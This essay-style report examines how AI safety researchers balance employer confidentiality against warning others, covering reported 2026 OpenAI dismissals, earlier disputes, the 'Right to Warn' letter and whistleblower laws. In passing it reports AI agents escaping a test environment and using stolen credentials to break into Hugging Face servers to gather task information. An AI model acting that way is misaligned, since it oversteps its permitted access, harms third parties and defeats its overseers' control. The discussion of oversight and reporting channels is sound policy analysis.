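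Safety researchers can more easily claim than capabilities researchers that they are hard to replace and are not speeding up the race, but the two kinds of work overlap. Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. Even Carlsmith's work on Claude's character could make the product more attractive to customers. He thought some people in AI safety had been too scrupulous about safety research that might also speed up capabilities, though he accepted that there were arguments on both sides.

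An organisation that loses a researcher to an AI developer should ask what the new job involves. Suppose a specialist in deceptive models leaves an evaluation organisation for a developer. Her safety work continues if she studies deception in the developer's newest system, but it stops if she works on pretraining, where her skills help the developer build its models.

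## When keeping confidences conflicts with warning others

A safety researcher who joins an AI developer promises to keep its secrets, which may include the most alarming thing she learns there. Employers hire for discretion about their own affairs, but a researcher who took the job because she fears AI may think she also has a duty to warn the people a dangerous system could hurt.

The document that would warn others often contains confidential information. A log of how a model escaped from its test environment can show an outside evaluator which safeguard failed, but it may also show a rival how the model works or a hacker which servers are weak. A company that forbids staff to send the log may be protecting the public, its business or its reputation, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

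Better screening will not resolve this conflict. A recruit who never reveals anything is a safe choice for the employer but will also keep quiet if the employer hides a danger, while one who would speak out may misjudge the danger or reveal more than the warning requires. Most employers would presumably like staff to raise concerns only inside the company, which is reasonable as long as somebody there acts on them.

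### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because they needed information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, which investigated and published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had reportedly worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI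 parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

A week later the three replied in a four-page open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and each also posted a short statement on social media. Their statements describe three different situations.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, he believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms while the company was still working out its policies for an unprecedented incident.

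Balesni worked with other companies on preserving monitorability, which means keeping a model's reasoning open enough for people to notice if it plans something harmful. According to the letter, he had the support of board members and executives, checked with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

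Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

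All three denied giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for a 1 September article about whether OpenAI could still monitor its new Astra model. They also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors less access.

OpenAI denied that it was punishing critics. In an internal memo it shared with reporters, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. That wording leaves open whether such sharing was part of the case against them. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

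### What has come out since

Later in October, news outlets reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging service Signal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, presumably not counting METR, which was investigating at OpenAI's request.

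Disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Both people who leak secrets and people who value their privacy have reason to use them, and once the messages are gone, nobody can check them to establish guilt or innocence. OpenAI did have grounds to worry about secrets at the time, since one of its engineers was under arrest in a separate case, accused of bugging a room where executives met.

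On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a company is not obliged to answer a letter from individual members of Congress.

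The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but Korbak and Balesni say that talking to outsiders was part of their work and that their managers knew about it. If that is right, the dispute is about how far their permission went, rather than about breaking a confidence for the public's sake.

Neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge the allegations. OpenAI has not identified the information or rules involved, or any harm that followed, though employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. The three have given their accounts, but nobody seems to have published the messages to Greenblatt, the material Balesni edited or the approvals he relied on. No outside body is known to have examined the evidence. The allegations differ so much that OpenAI could be right about one of the three and wrong about another.

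Even justified dismissals can make other staff too cautious. An employee who knows that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues over sensitive information, but not what they did wrong, cannot tell which of her own conversations are safe. She may stop talking to evaluators altogether, even if OpenAI would have welcomed those conversations.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman a few months earlier.

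Aschenbrenner told his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after checking it for sensitive details. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI had told him the security memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

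Aschenbrenner said this kind of exchange with outsiders was normal at OpenAI and that dozens of former colleagues agreed. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that if this account was true, the investigation had found nothing of substance. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

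His case resembles Balesni's. Both men say that they removed sensitive details before sharing material and that colleagues regarded such sharing as normal. Critics of OpenAI could see the two cases as the company using its secrecy rules against inconvenient staff, while defenders could see them as researchers from a close-knit field underestimating what an employer regards as secret. Both readings suggest that in two and a half years OpenAI had not made the limits on sharing clear enough for its safety staff to agree on them.

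The next dispute concerned people who had already left. A non-disparagement clause bars former employees from criticising the company, even if they rely only on public facts. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong one, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later counted OpenAI's departing safety staff, refused to sign, although he believed his family would lose about 85 per cent of its wealth.

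Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released most former staff from the clause within days. That summer, Anthropic said it was removing the non-disparagement clauses it had used in some severance agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

OpenAI dropped these clauses but kept its confidentiality agreements. A former employee could now call the company reckless, but could still be sued for revealing the document that had convinced her. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, credited the company for the change but wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

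Hilton was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Six of them signed anonymously. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the full text. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they concentrate on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI broke no law. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

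- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money people have already earned;
- to provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
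- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The fourth request was the most controversial because it would let employees decide when the company's procedures had failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. Those arrangements let staff report to the company, but the signatories also wanted a way to report to outside experts.

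### What whistleblower laws protect

California wrote part of this into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour would probably qualify. An engineer in another department who came across the same evidence might not, and a contractor would not. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,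 or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include an AI helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Such an employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish her for this or use a contract to prevent it. If she sues, she must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors every quarter.

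California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a suspected breach of law to a government agency or a manager. It makes an exception for employers' rules protecting trade secrets, but federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official solely to report a suspected breach of law.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including former staff, contractors, trainees and job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Workers can report inside the company or directly to the authorities, and the AI Office has run a confidential online channel since November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities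 fail to act in time, or if the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public. It gives little practical help to someone who works in San Francisco, who would have to fight a dismissal in an American court.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would cover warnings about dangers that break no existing law, without California's threshold of 50 casualties.

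Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is broader than SB 53 in one respect, because a worker can report a danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
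| EU directive | Current and former workers, contractors, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU laws | The employer or public authorities, and the public in some cases |
| British act | Workers, including many contractors | Breaches of law, dangers to health or safety | The employer or a regulator, and others under stricter conditions |
| US federal bill (not in force) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, serious dangers to the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

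### An incident log sent to an evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI developer finds a log showing that a model left its test environment and read another company's files. She tells her manager, who promises to look into it. An outside evaluator is about to publish a report on the model and appears to believe the model stayed inside the test environment. The researcher sends the evaluator the log.

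If her job includes giving such logs to this evaluator, she has not broken a confidence and does not need a whistleblower law to protect her. The remaining risk is that the company later interprets her job more narrowly than she did, which is roughly what Korbak says happened to him.

Without that permission, SB 53 would not protect her for sending the log to an evaluator, who is not the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague. The seriousness of the danger and the evaluator's discretion would not change this. She would have a stronger case over what she told her manager. If that conversation concerned a catastrophic risk and contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the log alone. A single intrusion may not count as a catastrophic risk, though, so she would need reasons to think that the same failure could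 hurt dozens of people or do a billion dollars of damage.

Moving her to Paris would help less than the directive's breadth suggests. She could send the log to the AI Office, and would have a good case for doing so if the company had failed to report a serious incident. But a private message to an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. The directive might protect her if she published the log in an emergency, yet not if she showed it privately to one expert. The company could close this gap by appointing the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive lets outside organisations do.

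She might succeed in London. The British act can protect a disclosure to almost anyone if the worker reasonably believes it is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and has already told the employer, and if a tribunal considers the disclosure reasonable in the circumstances. Telling an evaluator bound to secrecy would look more reasonable than telling a journalist, but she could not be sure of winning before she sent the message. The American federal bill would not cover the message, though it would let her take the log to a member of Congress.

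The American and EU rules therefore direct her to officials, who can compel a company to answer but may struggle to interpret a long record of an AI agent's actions. METR's staff could probably interpret it much faster. *A Right to Warn* asked for a route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but neither California nor the EU gave staff a general right to use one.

Evaluators' employees have a similar problem, because SB 53's special protections cover only developers' staff. A METR employee who thought a developer was hiding a dangerous result would have to rely on the general law, which mainly covers illegal conduct.

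### Rules and channels that could reduce the conflict

Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from not knowing what the researcher may send. A developer could remove much of it with a written rule covering who the evaluator is, what staff may share without asking, and who decides about everything else and how quickly. For instance, the rule might allow incident logs once staff have removed passwords and customers' data, require approval for details of a model's design, and give the approver two working days. If the approver refuses, the evaluator should learn that the developer has withheld something, even if it does not learn what.

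The rule should also name the channel staff should use to share material. If they use a company system that keeps a copy, an honest employee can later prove what she shared and who approved it, and the employer can prove a leak. Private chats with disappearing messages leave neither of them with that evidence. A company system would do little to stop a determined leaker, who could still use a private phone.

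OpenAI has moved in this direction since the dismissals. In September 2026 it published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff will work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, settling disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

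OpenAI included METR, so it did not use the dismissals to end its work with METR, as the three had feared it would. Their worry about limited access has more support. Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but safety researchers told NPR that the new programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pledge remained unmet.

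An assessor on site can ask to see a log, so an employee does not have to decide alone whether to send it. This helps only if the assessor knows what to ask for and staff feel free to answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused it access to something important, Apollo could presumably say publicly, without revealing the secret, that its assessment was incomplete.

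A company can name the people who will receive concerns that do not involve an evaluator, including at least one person who does not report to the executives responsible for the launch. The best evidence that internal channels help comes from other industries. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal hotline reports from employees of American public companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. But the hotlines may not have caused this, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits.

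A reporting channel also has to reach someone who is willing to delay a product. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The employees had used the internal route that employers prefer, and a hotline would not have changed the answer unless it reached someone with the authority to overrule those executives.

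No one has yet shown that any of these measures reduces leaks or suppressed warnings at an AI developer. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, so the first evidence from inside the new programme should arrive in spring 2027. It would be useful to ask staff anonymously, before and after, whether they know what they may tell an assessor and whether they have held back anything they thought the assessor should hear. Developers could ask job candidates a similar question by describing an incident log at interview and asking whom they would tell first. The candidate could then ask what the company would do if that person took no action.
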